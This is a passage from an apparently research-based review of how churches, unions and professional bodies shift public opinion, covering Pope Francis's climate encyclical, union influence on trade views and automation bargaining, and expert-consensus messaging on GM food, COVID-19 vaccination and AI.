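A second team, from Yale and George Mason universities, was more hopeful. It surveyed the same 905 people in the spring of 2015 and again in October, after the pope's visit to the United States, and concluded that his teaching had contributed to greater public engagement, Commonweal reported. The share of Catholics who said global warming was happening rose from 64% to 74%, and the share of all Americans from 62% to 66%, according to Quartz's *The Pope Francis effect*. If a fifth of the panel was Catholic, the share among everyone else rose by only 2 or 3 points. Yet just 18% of Catholics had heard the pope's views discussed in church even a little, while 56% had come across them in the media, according to Religion News Service's *Pope moves the needle on global warming. A little* (2015).

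Schonfeld and Winter-Levy (2020), in *Factual or Moral Persuasion in the United States?*, used this panel to test whether Catholics who attended church at least weekly had changed their opinions more than other people. They compared Catholics and non-Catholics who did and did not attend weekly, adjusting for age, education, gender, ethnicity and party. Their main estimate is an interaction, which measures how much more weekly attendance was associated with a change in opinion among Catholics than among non-Catholics. The last column of the table converts their results to a scale of 0 to 100.

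| Opinion whose change they measured | People | Interaction (standard error) | In points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government, companies and citizens should do more (1 to 5) | 884 | 0.270 (0.130) | 7 (3) |
| Global warming is a religious issue (1 to 3) | 889 | 0.168 (0.091) | 8 (5) |
| Certainty that warming is happening (1 to 9), everyone | 889 | 0.220 (0.245) | 3 (3) |
| The same certainty, people who doubted it in March | 181 | 1.279 (0.723) | 16 (9) |

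Only the first result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The largest comes from the 181 doubters, and its standard error implies that only about a dozen of them were Catholics who attended weekly. The first result is also smaller than it looks, because support for action rose by 0.087 (about 2 points on a 100-point scale) more among weekly churchgoing Catholics than among non-Catholics who did not attend weekly. The interaction is three times as large because the other two groups, churchgoing non-Catholics and Catholics who attended less often, seem to have moved slightly the other way. Schonfeld and Winter-Levy reply that their estimates are probably too low, because everyone in the comparison groups could also hear the pope.

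Schonfeld and Winter-Levy then asked which of Francis's claims had mattered, the factual one that scientists agree the climate is warming or the moral one that believers have a duty to protect the environment. Churchgoing Catholics who became more certain of warming also became more supportive of action. Support rose much less among those who came to see warming as a religious issue. The researchers conclude that the pope changed policy preferences only by changing factual beliefs.

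These data do not settle the question. The pattern was almost identical across the whole sample, most of whom were not churchgoing Catholics, so it may reflect how climate opinions are related in general. People who come to favour action may also report more certainty afterwards to fit their new view. And because the survey offered nine possible answers on certainty but only three on religion, it could detect small changes in certainty much more easily than small changes in religion.

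Schonfeld and Winter-Levy also analysed 815 interviews conducted in five European countries within 15 days of publication. After publication, Catholics' identification with caring for nature rose by 0.26 points on a six-point scale relative to other people's. The result is significant only at the 10% level, and people may hold this general attitude without wanting any change in the law.

### Experiments with the pope's name and face

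Experiments avoid the problem of who hears the news, because researchers decide who sees a message from the pope. Buckley (2020), in *Religious Elite Cues, Internal Division, and the Impact of Pope Francis*, gave a nationally representative sample of Catholic voters either Francis's environmental message or a similar one from unnamed environmental leaders. Naming Francis affected conservatives and very religious Catholics, but no differently from other Catholics. The effect differed sharply between people who already approved of his leadership and people who did not.

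In May 2016, 11 months after the encyclical, Jonathon Schuldt of Cornell University and his colleagues surveyed 1,212 American adults. They showed half of them a picture of Francis and asked how familiar they were with his views on climate change. Jacobs reports in *The Lasting Effects of Pope Francis' Climate Change Edict* that 51% of this half then called climate change a moral issue, compared with 46% of the others. Among Republicans, the figures were 39% and 30%. On a simple comparison of percentages, the overall difference of 5 points has a standard error of about 3, so it could be due to chance.

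The picture of the pope raised the share of Democrats who felt personally responsible for contributing to climate change from 56% to 64%, but the share among Republicans stayed at 36%. Seeing the picture made Republicans more likely to call climate change a moral issue, but not more likely to feel responsible for it.

A third experiment, *The Pope, Politics, and Climate Change* (Myrick and Comfort, 2019), used news stories about climate change or poverty, with or without Francis. Catholic Democrats supported climate policy more strongly when he appeared, and Catholic Independents supported it less. The experiment divided 415 participants among four versions of the story, so each comparison among Catholics must rest on a few dozen people at most.

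### Why the findings conflict

Much of the disagreement between the papers comes from their use of two different sets of interviews. Li and Landrum used interviews from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, while the Yale and George Mason team and Schonfeld and Winter-Levy used interviews from another panel. Two papers that used the same set may therefore agree only because they share its sampling error. The Annenberg interviews ended on 2 July, when commentators were still arguing about the encyclical. The other panel's interviews ended in October, after weeks of coverage of the pope's popular visit. Li and colleagues suggest that opinion may have moved in the pope's favour as the news became less contentious.

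The researchers also studied different people. Someone who has heard of an encyclical may be a Fox News viewer who heard only criticism of it. *Even the Pope Has Difficulty Convincing People of Climate Change*, a conference paper on the Annenberg data, found that Fox viewers who had heard of the encyclical were more likely to deny climate change and rated the pope less credible. Many Catholics also seldom go to Mass. If a third of Catholics attend weekly and their opinion rises by 7 points while nobody else's changes, the average Catholic moves by just over 2 points. A comparison of all Catholics with everyone else would probably miss a change that small.

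The studies also measured different opinions. Li's index combined beliefs about causes, seriousness and scientific agreement. Schuldt's clearest result was about whether the issue is moral, and Schonfeld and Winter-Levy's was about who should do more. A Catholic can accept that climate change is a moral question and still oppose a carbon tax. Opinions about policy matter most for law, and the Yale and George Mason team found only small changes in support for national climate policies (Myers, Roser‐Renouf and colleagues, 2017, *Exposure to the Pope's Climate Change Message Activated Convinced Americans*).

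### How a believer can keep both church and party

A Catholic who votes Republican, trusts the pope and thinks the danger of climate change is exaggerated faces a conflict when Pope Francis calls the problem urgent. Psychologists call the resulting discomfort dissonance, and she can relieve it in several ways. She could change her mind about the climate, but then she would disagree with her party, her friends and the commentators she listens to. Leaving the Church would be even harder. The easiest way is to decide that the pope is a good guide to faith but not to climate science, which lets her keep going to Mass and voting as before.

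Some politicians gave Catholics an argument for setting aside the Church's position on science or economic policy. Rick Santorum, a Catholic and former Republican senator, said the Church would be better off "leaving science to scientists". Jeb Bush, a Catholic then running for president, said he did not get his economic policy from the pope.

In Li's surveys, conservative Catholics who had heard of the encyclical rated the pope less credible on climate change than those who had not, while liberal Catholics who had heard of it rated him more credible. But the gap between conservatives and liberals associated with awareness was smaller among Catholics than among non-Catholics, and the panel also suggested that conservative Catholics were less willing than other conservatives to lower their rating of him. Loyalty to the Church seems to have protected his reputation somewhat without changing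 many minds about the climate.

Lower trust does not prove that people are defending their party, because an impartial person who doubted the danger would also trust the pope less after hearing him. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that climate change is urgent and a 60% chance that the pope is well informed about it. A well-informed pope calls it urgent only if it is, and an ill-informed one calls it urgent half the time whatever the truth. The chance of hearing that it is urgent is then

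0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.26.

Only 0.06 of that 0.26 comes from a well-informed pope, so after hearing the statement the listener should put the chance that he is well informed at 0.06 ÷ 0.26, or 23%. The chance that climate change is urgent rises to 0.08 ÷ 0.26, or 31%. The same calculation gives very different results for other listeners.

| Listener | Chance that climate change is urgent, before and after | Chance that the pope is well informed, before and after |
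|---|---|---|
| Already worried, trusts the pope | 90% → 97% | 60% → 73% |
| Doubtful, trusts the pope | 10% → 31% | 60% → 23% |
| Doubtful, already distrusts him on science | 10% → 14% | 20% → 5% |

The third listener's opinion hardly changes, which suggests why politicians' early attacks on the pope mattered. Anyone already convinced by these attacks that he knew little about science would learn almost nothing from the encyclical. This is consistent with Buckley's finding that reactions depended on earlier opinions of Francis.

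In this model, hearing the pope never makes a listener less worried. If conservatives did become less concerned, there must have been another cause, such as a wish to side with their party against a critic or the counterarguments they heard along with the news. The evidence for such a backfire comes from comparing people who had heard of the encyclical with people who had not, and the panel did not confirm it. The safer reading is that conservatives discounted the pope and kept their existing opinions.

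### How long it lasts, who moves and when it divides people

After both statements, the measured change was small or soon faded. Within about two years, the gap between Catholic and Protestant opinion on military spending had returned to its usual size. Landrum and Vasquez (2020), in *Polarized U.S. publics, Pope Francis, and climate change*, reviewed studies of the encyclical and called the overall increases in concern small and potentially temporary. Nearly a year later, people in Schuldt's photograph experiment still connected Francis with the climate when researchers reminded them of him. This suggests that the association can outlast the change in opinion, and that a church may revive a fading effect by repeating its message. The bishops did little to repeat their message in the parishes.

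Committed Catholics appear to have changed their views more than nominal ones in both cases, though the evidence is stronger for 1983. In the pooled experiments, devout people responded no more than others. But outside the laboratory, committed members are more likely to come across their church's views, and to do so repeatedly, so they could change more without being any easier to persuade.

A church's message may also lead people who already agree with it to do more. Myers and colleagues used the Yale and George Mason panel to compare people's actions before and after the encyclical. Each extra unit of concern about the climate multiplied the odds of having rewarded an environmentally responsible company by about 1.6 among people who had heard little of the pope's message, and by about 2.6 among those who had heard a great deal. Willingness to join a campaign followed the same pattern,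 but the result for contacting government officials was not significant, and the message had no effect on people with little concern about the climate. Exposure was again self-reported, so people who cared more may have remembered more of the news and more of their own actions.

The two cases differ most on polarisation, most likely because of what the parties had done beforehand. By 2015, Republican and Democratic voters had been moving apart on climate change for more than a decade, and prominent Republicans gave Catholics a reason to disregard the pope. In 1983 the bishops faced a Republican president, but most Catholics already favoured a nuclear freeze, and the White House responded politely. A church statement thus seems most likely to divide people when party leaders have already taken opposite sides and are willing to challenge the church in public. This makes the parties' early reactions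 to Pope Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical on AI important. Two cases cannot prove this pattern, especially since the 2015 surveys may have recorded divisions that existed before anyone had heard of that year's encyclical.

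## Unions and the slow persuasion of members

Few American Catholics heard their priest discuss the bishops' letter on nuclear arms. A union has more chances to reach its members. It holds meetings, sends newsletters and usually has stewards, colleagues who take members' complaints to managers and pass on union news. Members may hear about an issue many times over several years, often from someone they work beside.

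Members have a stake in most of what their union discusses, and they can judge their leaders by what they win in each new contract. A parishioner has no comparable way to test a bishop's judgement on the climate. Members who trust union officials for raising their wages may also accept their views on something harder to judge, such as a trade treaty. But many members skip the meetings and throw away the newsletter, and those who joined because they already agreed with the union have little left to learn from it.

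### Car workers and the Korean trade agreement

In *Informed Preferences* (2017), Kim and Margalit tested whether unions change members' views on trade. They surveyed more than 4,000 American workers, both union members and non-members in each of 12 industries with very different exposure to globalisation. Unlike most surveys, theirs recorded which union each member belonged to, how much it told members about policy and whether they knew its position. They also gave every union a "protectionism score" based on its lobbying and official statements on trade bills.

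Protectionist unions talked to their members about trade more than other unions did, and their members were more likely to know the union's position and to be protectionist themselves. Non-union workers in the same industries showed no such pattern. If foreign competition had made both the unions and their members protectionist, it should have affected these non-union workers too.

Kim and Margalit used two tests to check whether protectionist workers were simply choosing protectionist unions. One relied on right-to-work laws, which in some states bar unions from requiring workers to pay dues as a condition of employment. Membership in those states is more a matter of choice, so if self-selection explained the pattern, members' views should match their union's more closely there. Kim and Margalit found no systematic difference between states with and without these laws. According to the abstract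 of *Informed Preferences*, self-selection accounts for at most a quarter of the union effect. The right-to-work test is indirect, though, and could miss a modest difference if the survey reached few union members in those states.

Their other test used a change of position by the United Auto Workers (UAW), the main American car workers' union. For years the UAW opposed a trade agreement with South Korea, which it said threatened tens of thousands of American jobs, but it endorsed the agreement after negotiators revised it. Kim and Margalit explain in *Unions don't just channel the political preferences of their workers* (2017) that unionised car workers had been much more protectionist than non-union workers in the industry. After the endorsement, union members' support for trade restrictions fell sharply, while the views of non-union workers did not change in the same way.

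Kaplan and Naidu (2024) put the change at roughly 80% to 40% in *Between Government and Market*, a review of research on unions and politics, although they mistakenly say the union turned against the agreement. Even if only 50 unionised car workers had answered before the endorsement and 50 after it, the standard error of such a fall would be about 9 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

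The endorsement may not have caused the whole change, because the agreement had changed as well. In *UAW backs Korea trade agreement*, the union's president, Bob King, gave the new provisions on cars as the reason for its support. Some members may have been responding to these better terms, though most of them probably learned of the terms from the union. Non-union car workers are also an imperfect comparison group, because many of them build cars for foreign companies, including Korean ones, and so had different interests in the agreement.

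### Dockworkers who oppose free trade

More trade means more work for dockworkers on the American West Coast, yet their union, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), vocally opposes trade liberalisation. *Provoking Preferences* (Ahlquist, Clayton and Levi, 2014) traces the union's position over several decades and uses a survey to compare the trade views of people affiliated with the union with those of otherwise similar non-members. It concludes that membership affects the opinions members express, and that standard theories of international trade struggle to explain the results.

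Few people probably took a job on the docks because of the union's views on trade, but some may have grown up in dockworkers' families and absorbed those views before they joined. Surveys also can't be used to distinguish members who have changed their minds from members who have learned what a loyal member is supposed to say. The difference may not matter much to a union trying to change a law, as long as members also vote and march in line with their stated views.

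### Evidence that membership changes little

The largest study of union membership and politics, however, found no evidence that joining a union has a substantive effect on political attitudes or participation. *The Minimal Effects of Union Membership on Political Behavior* (Yan, 2025) combined 14 panel surveys conducted between 1956 and 2022, with 49,638 respondents. It compared how people's politics changed when they joined a union with how other people's changed over the same period. In many cases the data rule out even modest effects. Frymer and Grumbach (2020) had reported that workers who join unions become less racially resentful, but Yan found no effect when he repeated the analysis with stricter controls.

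Kaplan and Naidu, who reviewed an earlier version of Yan's paper, consider it the most convincing work on whether union membership changes members' views. Yan's p-values from many tests were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be if membership has no effect. Members were only slightly more liberal than other people before they joined, so they had room to become more liberal. The estimated effect did not grow with years of membership, which counts against the idea that persuasion builds up over time.

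The main objection to Yan's method is that it depends on people reporting their membership correctly. Suppose that of every 100 non-members in a survey, three join a union by the next interview and two others wrongly say they have. Only three of the five apparent joiners are real, so the estimated effect will be 60% of the true one. Yan replies that such errors are too rare to matter much.

Hadziabdic and Baccaro, in *A Switch or a Process*, used panel surveys of Swiss and British workers and found that political attitudes also begin to shift well before people join a union, so comparing answers from just before and just after joining would miss this early change. But the early shift may come from whatever led the person to join, such as a bad employer, and not from the union. German and British panel data in *The wind of no change* (2024) indicate that unions mainly attract people who already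 share their politics. They had a small leftward influence on wage earners who joined, but none on working-class members.

The trade studies and Yan's study can both be right because they measured different things. Yan averaged across all unions and looked at general political attitudes and participation, which many unions may rarely discuss with their members. Kim and Margalit looked at one economic issue that some unions took a clear position on and discussed often. The car workers also seem to have changed their views soon after their union did. Years of contact may therefore matter mostly because members learn whom to trust on questions about their jobs, and can then quickly adopt a new position when the union takes one.

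### Do unions change members' views of technology?

Nobody seems to have published a study that isolates a union's effect on members' views of nuclear power, automation or self-driving vehicles, or a farmers' organisation's effect on members' views of GM crops. Comparing members with non-members would not isolate this effect, because worry about technology may lead people to join unions. Golin and Rauh, in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, surveyed a representative sample of the American workforce and found that people who feared losing their jobs to robots or AI were much more likely to say they intended to join a union.

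The trade results may not apply to automation. Kaplan and Naidu point out that workers probably knew less about trade policy than their unions did, and that unions and employers were likely to agree about it. With automation, workers hear opposing accounts when their employer wants a machine and their union does not, and they may also see for themselves what the machine does.

Unions have rarely had a stake in IVF, embryonic stem cells or cloning, because these technologies employ few people and threaten few jobs. A union leader who needs Catholic and secular members to stand together in a pay dispute also has little to gain from taking a side on embryos. There appears to be no study of unions' influence on their members' opinions about these technologies.

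Nuclear power was different, because it provided jobs. According to Southern Exposure's *Anti-Union, Pro-Nuke Contractors*, labour made up 35% to 40% of the cost of a nuclear plant, compared with 25% for a coal-fired one, and building a typical reactor could bring construction workers as much as $400 million. The building unions strongly supported nuclear power. According to *Labor's disenchantment with nuclear power*, dozens of their leaders joined the industry's campaign committees, while the anti-nuclear movement drew much of its labour support from activists who were also challenging their own unions' leaders. About two decades after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the journal of the IBEW, the electrical workers' union, was still promoting nuclear power to members with arguments from the industry's trade association, though no one measured whether it persuaded them.

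### Bargaining over the container

A union can also change how employers use a technology without persuading anyone outside the negotiations. In the 1950s West Coast dockworkers still moved most cargo by hand, under work rules that fixed the size of each gang and the weight of each load. Shipping companies wanted to use containers and cranes, which would need far fewer men. The dockworkers' union, the ILWU, had resisted for years, but its leaders decided that the machines would come anyway and that the union should negotiate compensation for accepting them.

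Under the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement of 1960, the employers gained the right to bring in machines and drop many of the old rules. In return, they promised not to lay off fully registered dockworkers and paid about $5 million a year into a fund that supported early retirement and protected dockworkers' earnings if machines reduced their work. The deal protected the men already on the register much better than casual workers or anyone who might have sought a job later. It changed how ports along a whole coast handled cargo, although no legislature voted on it and most Americans probably never heard of it.

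Other unions' choices depended on who their members were. *Unions and the Political Economy of Automation* (Parker, 2022) compares industrial unions, whose members did many kinds of work, with the New York newspaper typographers, who all did the same job. The industrial unions cautiously accepted automation because they expected it to help the wider economy and improve the work of those who kept their jobs. The typographers held off automation for more than a decade through a costly campaign. In 1974 they let two of the city's largest newspapers automate in exchange for lifetime jobs for the existing printers.

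Bargaining gives a union power only where it has members and can credibly threaten to stop work. Within those limits, bargaining can work quickly, and unions now use it on AI. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) reports that, in a 2025 survey, members whose contracts covered automated management said they understood the tools better and had more say over their use. This is a correlation and does not show that the contracts caused the difference.

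### Lawmakers, money and votes

Unions also press lawmakers directly. American unions spend far less on lobbying than business does, and Kaplan and Naidu found almost no quantitative research on what union lobbying achieves. A union's position can influence other organisations. In These Times' *UAW President* reported that when the UAW endorsed the Korean agreement, the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, held back a statement it had drafted. A political director at another manufacturing union said his union would normally have attacked the agreement but did not want to endanger its joint bargaining with the UAW.

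Unions in some countries have the kind of institutional access that Grzymała-Busse describes for churches. Kaplan and Naidu cite Matto Mildenberger's comparison of climate policy in Australia, Norway and the United States. He found that in Norway, where unions have strong party ties and negotiate formally with the government, it was easier to design policies that relied more on incentives than penalties and so met less resistance from threatened industries.

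Unions can also change who gets elected. *From the Bargaining Table to the Ballot Box* (Feigenbaum, Hertel-Fernandez and Williamson, 2018) compared neighbouring counties across state borders when only one of the two states passed a right-to-work law, which weakens unions. After such laws passed, the Democratic share of the vote fell by about 3.5 percentage points and turnout by about 2.

Lost persuasion of members can hardly explain a fall that large. Suppose that a law takes 4% of voters out of unions and that a fifth of them switch from the Democrats to the Republicans as a result. The Democratic share would then fall by

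0.04 × 0.20 = 0.008, or 0.8 points.

Much of the rest probably comes from the volunteers, donations and help with turnout that unions provide. British evidence fits this explanation. Kaplan and Naidu report Alexander Fouirnaies's finding that union sponsorship raised Labour candidates' vote share by 6 points, but had no effect where legal limits on campaign spending were binding. Voters seem to have responded to the campaigns the money paid for, and very little to the endorsement itself.

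### Few members, and members who disagree

Even a very persuasive union reaches few people. The UAW had fewer than 400,000 active members when it endorsed the Korean agreement. If opinion among them had shifted by 40 points, as it did among the car workers in Kim and Margalit's survey, national opinion would have moved by less than 0.1 points. The long fall in membership has left unions with less money, fewer volunteers and fewer people to persuade.

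Many members also vote against their leaders' advice. American unions have generally been close allies of the Democrats since the New Deal of the 1930s (Hertel-Fernandez, Kiefel and Yan, *The Varied Voice of Labor*, 2025). Yet in the 2024 presidential election, exit polls cited by Kaplan and Naidu showed members only 6 points more likely than non-members to support the Democrat. Because the race was close, more than four in ten members must have voted for someone else. The link between union membership and support for the Democrats has weakened over the decades.

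Workers outside a union may ignore its position or react against it. Strikes and restrictions on new machines can cause delays and raise prices for people who get nothing from the settlement, and voters who dislike unions may oppose a bill because a union endorses it. The trade surveys show little sign of such a backlash among non-members in the same industries, whose views were unrelated to the union's position. But these workers shared an employer's interests with union members, and the surveys did not cover the customers and taxpayers who would bear the cost of a union's victory.

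## Professional bodies and expert agreement: the case of GM food

A union can talk to its members every week, while professional bodies seldom speak to the public. But a medical association or an academy of science can survey thousands of experts and publish the results. Psychologists call a statement that most experts in a field agree on a fact a "consensus message". GM food is a good test of such messages because expert and public opinion differ so widely. When the Pew Research Center asked in 2014 whether GM food was safe to eat, 88% of the scientists in its survey said yes, compared with 37% of American adults.

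### The gateway belief model

In 2015 the psychologist Sander van der Linden and his colleagues proposed the gateway belief model to explain how a consensus message about climate change could win support for action. The same steps apply to GM food. Suppose a woman thinks that 60% of scientists consider it safe, then reads that 90% do and raises her estimate to 80%. Because she trusts experts, she becomes a little surer that the food is safe. She then worries less and becomes a little less keen on a ban. According to the model, the message affects her view of the ban only through these earlier steps, and the change gets smaller at each step.

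### What the experiments on GM food found

In *Applying the Gateway Belief Model to Genetically Modified Food Perceptions*, Dixon (2016) described the first tests of the model on GM food. In two online experiments, some people read that 90% of scientists believe GM food is safe to eat. They raised their estimates of scientific agreement, but on average they became no surer that the food was safe. Those who already opposed GM food responded least.

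Kerr and Wilson (2018), in *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, ran a similar experiment with 696 psychology students in New Zealand. Some read that 97% of food scientists agree that GM food is safe. Their average estimate of agreement rose from 57% to 87%, while a comparison group's stayed at 57% to 58%. On a 1 to 7 scale of belief in GM safety, the readers then scored 4.37 and the comparison group 4.02. That gap is about 6 points on a 100-point scale, much smaller than the 30-point rise in estimated agreement. A message about scientific agreement on climate change raised estimates of that agreement from 79% to 92% but did not change belief, perhaps because most of these students already accepted the science.

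The 30-point rise probably overstates how much the students' beliefs changed. They had to type the percentage into a box straight after reading it, so some may have just remembered the number when the researchers asked again. Kerr and Wilson also took the 97% figure from climate science and acknowledge that it probably doesn't match the real level of agreement about GM food, so a professional body would have to use a different number that it could defend.

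Expert bodies often make statements without giving the share of scientists who agree. In an American online experiment, about 480 people read either a history of baseball or a shortened version of one of four real statements. The 2016 report of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine and a letter to Greenpeace from more than 100 Nobel laureates supported the safety of GM food. The other two statements disputed that scientists agreed. One came from a European network of critical scientists, and the other from two authors who pointed out that six of the 20 members of the academies' panel had received money from biotechnology companies. Readers understood the messages, and 95% of those who saw the academies' statement took it to mean that GM food was safe. But none of the four statements changed average concern about GM food or the average estimate of how many scientists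 think it safe. That estimate was about 60% in the baseball group.

*Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science*, a 2022 meta-analysis of 43 experiments on climate change, GM food and vaccination, helps interpret this result. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Experiments | Effect on estimated agreement | Effect on belief in the fact |
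|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.68) | 0.12 (0.09 to 0.15) |
| Climate change | 0.56 (0.41 to 0.72) | 0.12 (0.08 to 0.15) |
| GM food | 0.56 (0.19 to 0.92) | 0.16 (0.08 to 0.23) |
| Preregistered only | 0.36 (0.09 to 0.64) | 0.08 (−0.02 to 0.18) |

Only two experiments dealt with vaccination, too few for a useful average. The last row covers experiments whose researchers published their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the favourable results. The effects in these experiments are smaller, though the difference could be due to chance.

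The standard deviation of the New Zealand students' beliefs about GM food was about 20 points out of 100, so an effect of 0.16 standard deviations is about 3 points. Religious messages moved opinion by about 1 point on average, but those experiments mostly measured political attitudes, which are probably harder to change than beliefs about facts.

With about 95 people in each group, the American experiment had perhaps one chance in four of detecting a 0.16 change in belief, so its null result on concern is weak evidence that concern did not change. It would very probably have detected a change of 0.55 in estimated agreement, but it found none. The large change in estimated agreement in the other experiments therefore seems to depend on giving people a percentage to repeat.

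### From belief to support for a policy

Support for policy is harder to change than belief. Among 10,527 people in 27 countries, the standard message about scientific agreement on climate change corrected people's estimates of that agreement by about half a standard deviation, raised belief in climate change by a tenth of a standard deviation or less, and did not directly change support for public action. *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025) nevertheless concludes that stressing scientific agreement increases support for action, through small changes in beliefs and emotions.

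These findings conflict partly because the indirect effect is hard to measure. Researchers randomise who reads the message but not who accepts it. A student who already likes GM food may be more likely both to accept the 97% figure and to call the food safe, so the analysis would overstate how much accepting the figure affects beliefs about safety. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* describes the same problem with vaccination. In studies run in December 2021, people who perceived more agreement among experts were much more likely to support vaccination, but the researchers found no evidence that one caused the other.

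The best evidence that telling people about expert consensus can change their views on GM policy comes from Spain. *When experts matter* (Lyons, Mérola and colleagues, 2024) tested several versions of such messages in a national sample of 5,087 people. On GM food, the messages raised people's estimates of expert agreement and their belief that the food is safe, and reduced support for a ban. The effects were modest, and stating a higher percentage of agreement did not consistently increase them. People with a conspiratorial view of the world were less convinced beforehand that GM food is safe, but the messages changed their views too.

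Audiences may also need to know what scientific agreement is. Newswise's *Understanding scientific consensus may correct misperceptions about GMOs but not climate change* describes an experiment in which Aart van Stekelenburg and his colleagues explained the idea of a scientific consensus and then reported what most scientists thought. This corrected false beliefs about GM food but worked less well on climate change.

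Opponents can use the same mechanism in reverse. *New evidence for the Gateway (mis)Belief Model* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which brief exposure to misinformation lowered people's estimates of agreement among climate scientists, along with their belief in climate change and support for action. Nearly all these experiments were done on screens. One exception, *Consensus Messaging Shifts Beliefs About Climate Change in a Field Experiment* (2026), tested short doorstep conversations in the United States, but with only 158 people.

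### Why the Czech doctors' message lasted

The strongest evidence that a professional body can change what people do comes from vaccination. In February 2021 the Czech Medical Chamber, which every doctor in the country must join, asked its members about the new COVID-19 vaccines. Of the 9,650 who replied, 89% trusted the vaccines and 90% had been vaccinated or intended to be. The most common guess among the public was that half of doctors trusted them.

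Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2022), in *Communicating doctors’ consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations*, then showed the survey's results to a random half of 2,101 Czech adults and told the other half nothing about it. Two weeks later, those who had seen the results put the share of doctors who trusted the vaccines 5 percentage points higher than the others did. By July, when every adult could get a vaccine, they were about 4 points more likely to have had one. Repeated interviews with the same people showed that this gap lasted until the end of November.

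The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. In the analysis that Bartoš and colleagues had preregistered, it averaged 3.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 0.5 to 6.5). When they also adjusted for small initial differences between the groups, it was 4.4 points. Between 70% and 75% of the comparison group had been vaccinated, so an extra 4 points cut the number of unvaccinated people by about a seventh. A separate survey agency got almost identical answers about vaccination, and checks of official certificates also supported the result, which makes it less likely that people lied to please the researchers.

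The effect probably lasted for several reasons. Bartoš and colleagues suggest that "90% of doctors trust the vaccines" is easy to remember and leaves people with less reason to keep looking for other opinions. The message also corrected a large misperception about doctors, whom most Czechs trust, and the gains came mainly from people who had underestimated doctors' support. Another reason is that people who got vaccinated stayed vaccinated even if they later forgot the message. That cannot be the whole explanation, because in September and November people who had seen the results were also about 4 points more likely to want a booster. People who had not seen them never caught up, despite government campaigns, tighter restrictions on the unvaccinated and a deadly wave of infections that autumn.

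The result has not replicated well in other countries. In *Medical Expert Endorsement Fails to Reduce Vaccine Hesitancy in U.K. Residents*, Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues (2023) found that messages built on medical experts' advice changed neither attitudes nor vaccination in Britain, although a similar effort had worked in Italy. Lyons and colleagues found that none of their vaccine messages had any effect in Spain. Correcting people's beliefs about what doctors think can help only where those beliefs are badly wrong, and no one seems to have measured how wrong they were there.

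Voting on a GM food ban also differs from getting vaccinated. Patients are used to taking their doctor's advice about their own bodies, while voters may be thinking about farmers, seed companies or nature as well as safety.

### Consensus messages about AI

Researchers have begun to test the gateway model on AI. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which consensus messages increased support for AI research and people's willingness to raise awareness of it. The effect was indirect. The messages raised people's estimates of scientific agreement, and higher estimates went with more favourable beliefs and more hope. Beliefs mattered more among people who doubted that scientists work well together, and hope mattered more among those who thought they do. As with GM food, an indirect effect does not prove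 that the change in estimates caused the other changes.

These messages promoted AI, so the results may not carry over to warnings about it. Another obstacle is that Americans trusted AI scientists less than climate scientists or scientists in general in surveys from 2023 to 2025, according to ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts*. The main reason was fear that AI research was having dangerous unintended consequences. People who distrust AI scientists for that reason might still believe them when they admit to a danger.

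Information about AI can also change people's views on policy. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (2025), Brodeur, Cook and Valenta gave 2,142 Americans either positive or negative information about AI's effect on the environment. The positive information made people more optimistic about that effect, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of government subsidies for adopting AI-enabled technology.

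Experts must also agree before a professional body can report a consensus. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why their assessments of catastrophic risk differ so much. A professional body could truthfully report that a given share of its members want stricter testing of AI systems, but it would have to report disagreement on the chance of catastrophe.

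### The British doctors who changed their minds

In May 1999 the British Medical Association (BMA), which then had more than 119,000 members, published *The Impact of Genetic Modification on Agriculture, Food and Health*. It was the first official opinion on GM crops from a British medical body, according to The Independent. The BMA wanted an open-ended moratorium on commercial planting until scientists knew more about the effects on health and the environment. The Irish Times reported in *BMA wants moratorium on GM crops while potential risks are examined* that Greenpeace immediately urged the prime minister to follow the doctors' advice.

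That same month, however, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body that studies ethical questions in medicine and biology, found no grounds for banning GM food or imposing a moratorium on planting, though it wanted new regulation. Voters who followed the news would have seen two respected institutions reach opposite conclusions within days.

The BMA went further in 2002, when it told a committee of the Scottish Parliament that crop trials should stop at once as a precaution. The Scottish Executive did not stop them. BBC News' *Doctors want GM crop ban* (2002) reported the Executive's reply that there was no evidence the trials were inherently harmful.

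By early 2003 the British Medical Association (BMA) was reviewing its position. The BBC reported that Sense About Science, a group that campaigns for the use of scientific evidence, had been urging it to do so. GMWatch, which opposes GM crops, attributed the review to lobbying in *BMA science director part of pro-GM lobby group* (2004). In *BMA on GM crops* (2003), the association called the BBC's account wrong and said that its 1999 report had always been interim, reflecting the early state of the evidence. Both accounts could be partly true, since a group can lobby for a review that new evidence also justifies.

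After a meeting of experts in June 2003, the British Medical Association published a second interim statement, *Genetically modified foods and health*, in 2004. The association found no robust evidence that GM food was unsafe, asked for more research and dropped its call for a moratorium.

It is hard to find any effect of either position on the law. Ministers had been negotiating a voluntary delay in commercial planting since 1998, and several supermarkets and food companies had promised to remove GM ingredients before the BMA's first statement in 1999, so the doctors joined a movement that was already succeeding. Campaigners used that statement for years. In March 2004, at about the time of the BMA's more reassuring revision, the government approved a GM maize in principle, but the company that owned it soon withdrew it, saying that the conditions made it uneconomic. British farmers have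 still never grown a GM crop commercially.

### What a national academy's report did

In May 2016 the American academies reported that they had found no substantiated evidence that existing GM crops were riskier to human health than conventional ones. They also found that GM crops had not increased yields as much as supporters had promised. Pollsters questioned 1,025 Americans in the week before the report was published and another 1,008 in the few days after. The second group saw slightly less risk to society in GM food, though no more benefit. Twitter posts about GM food also became less negative, but only for about a week.

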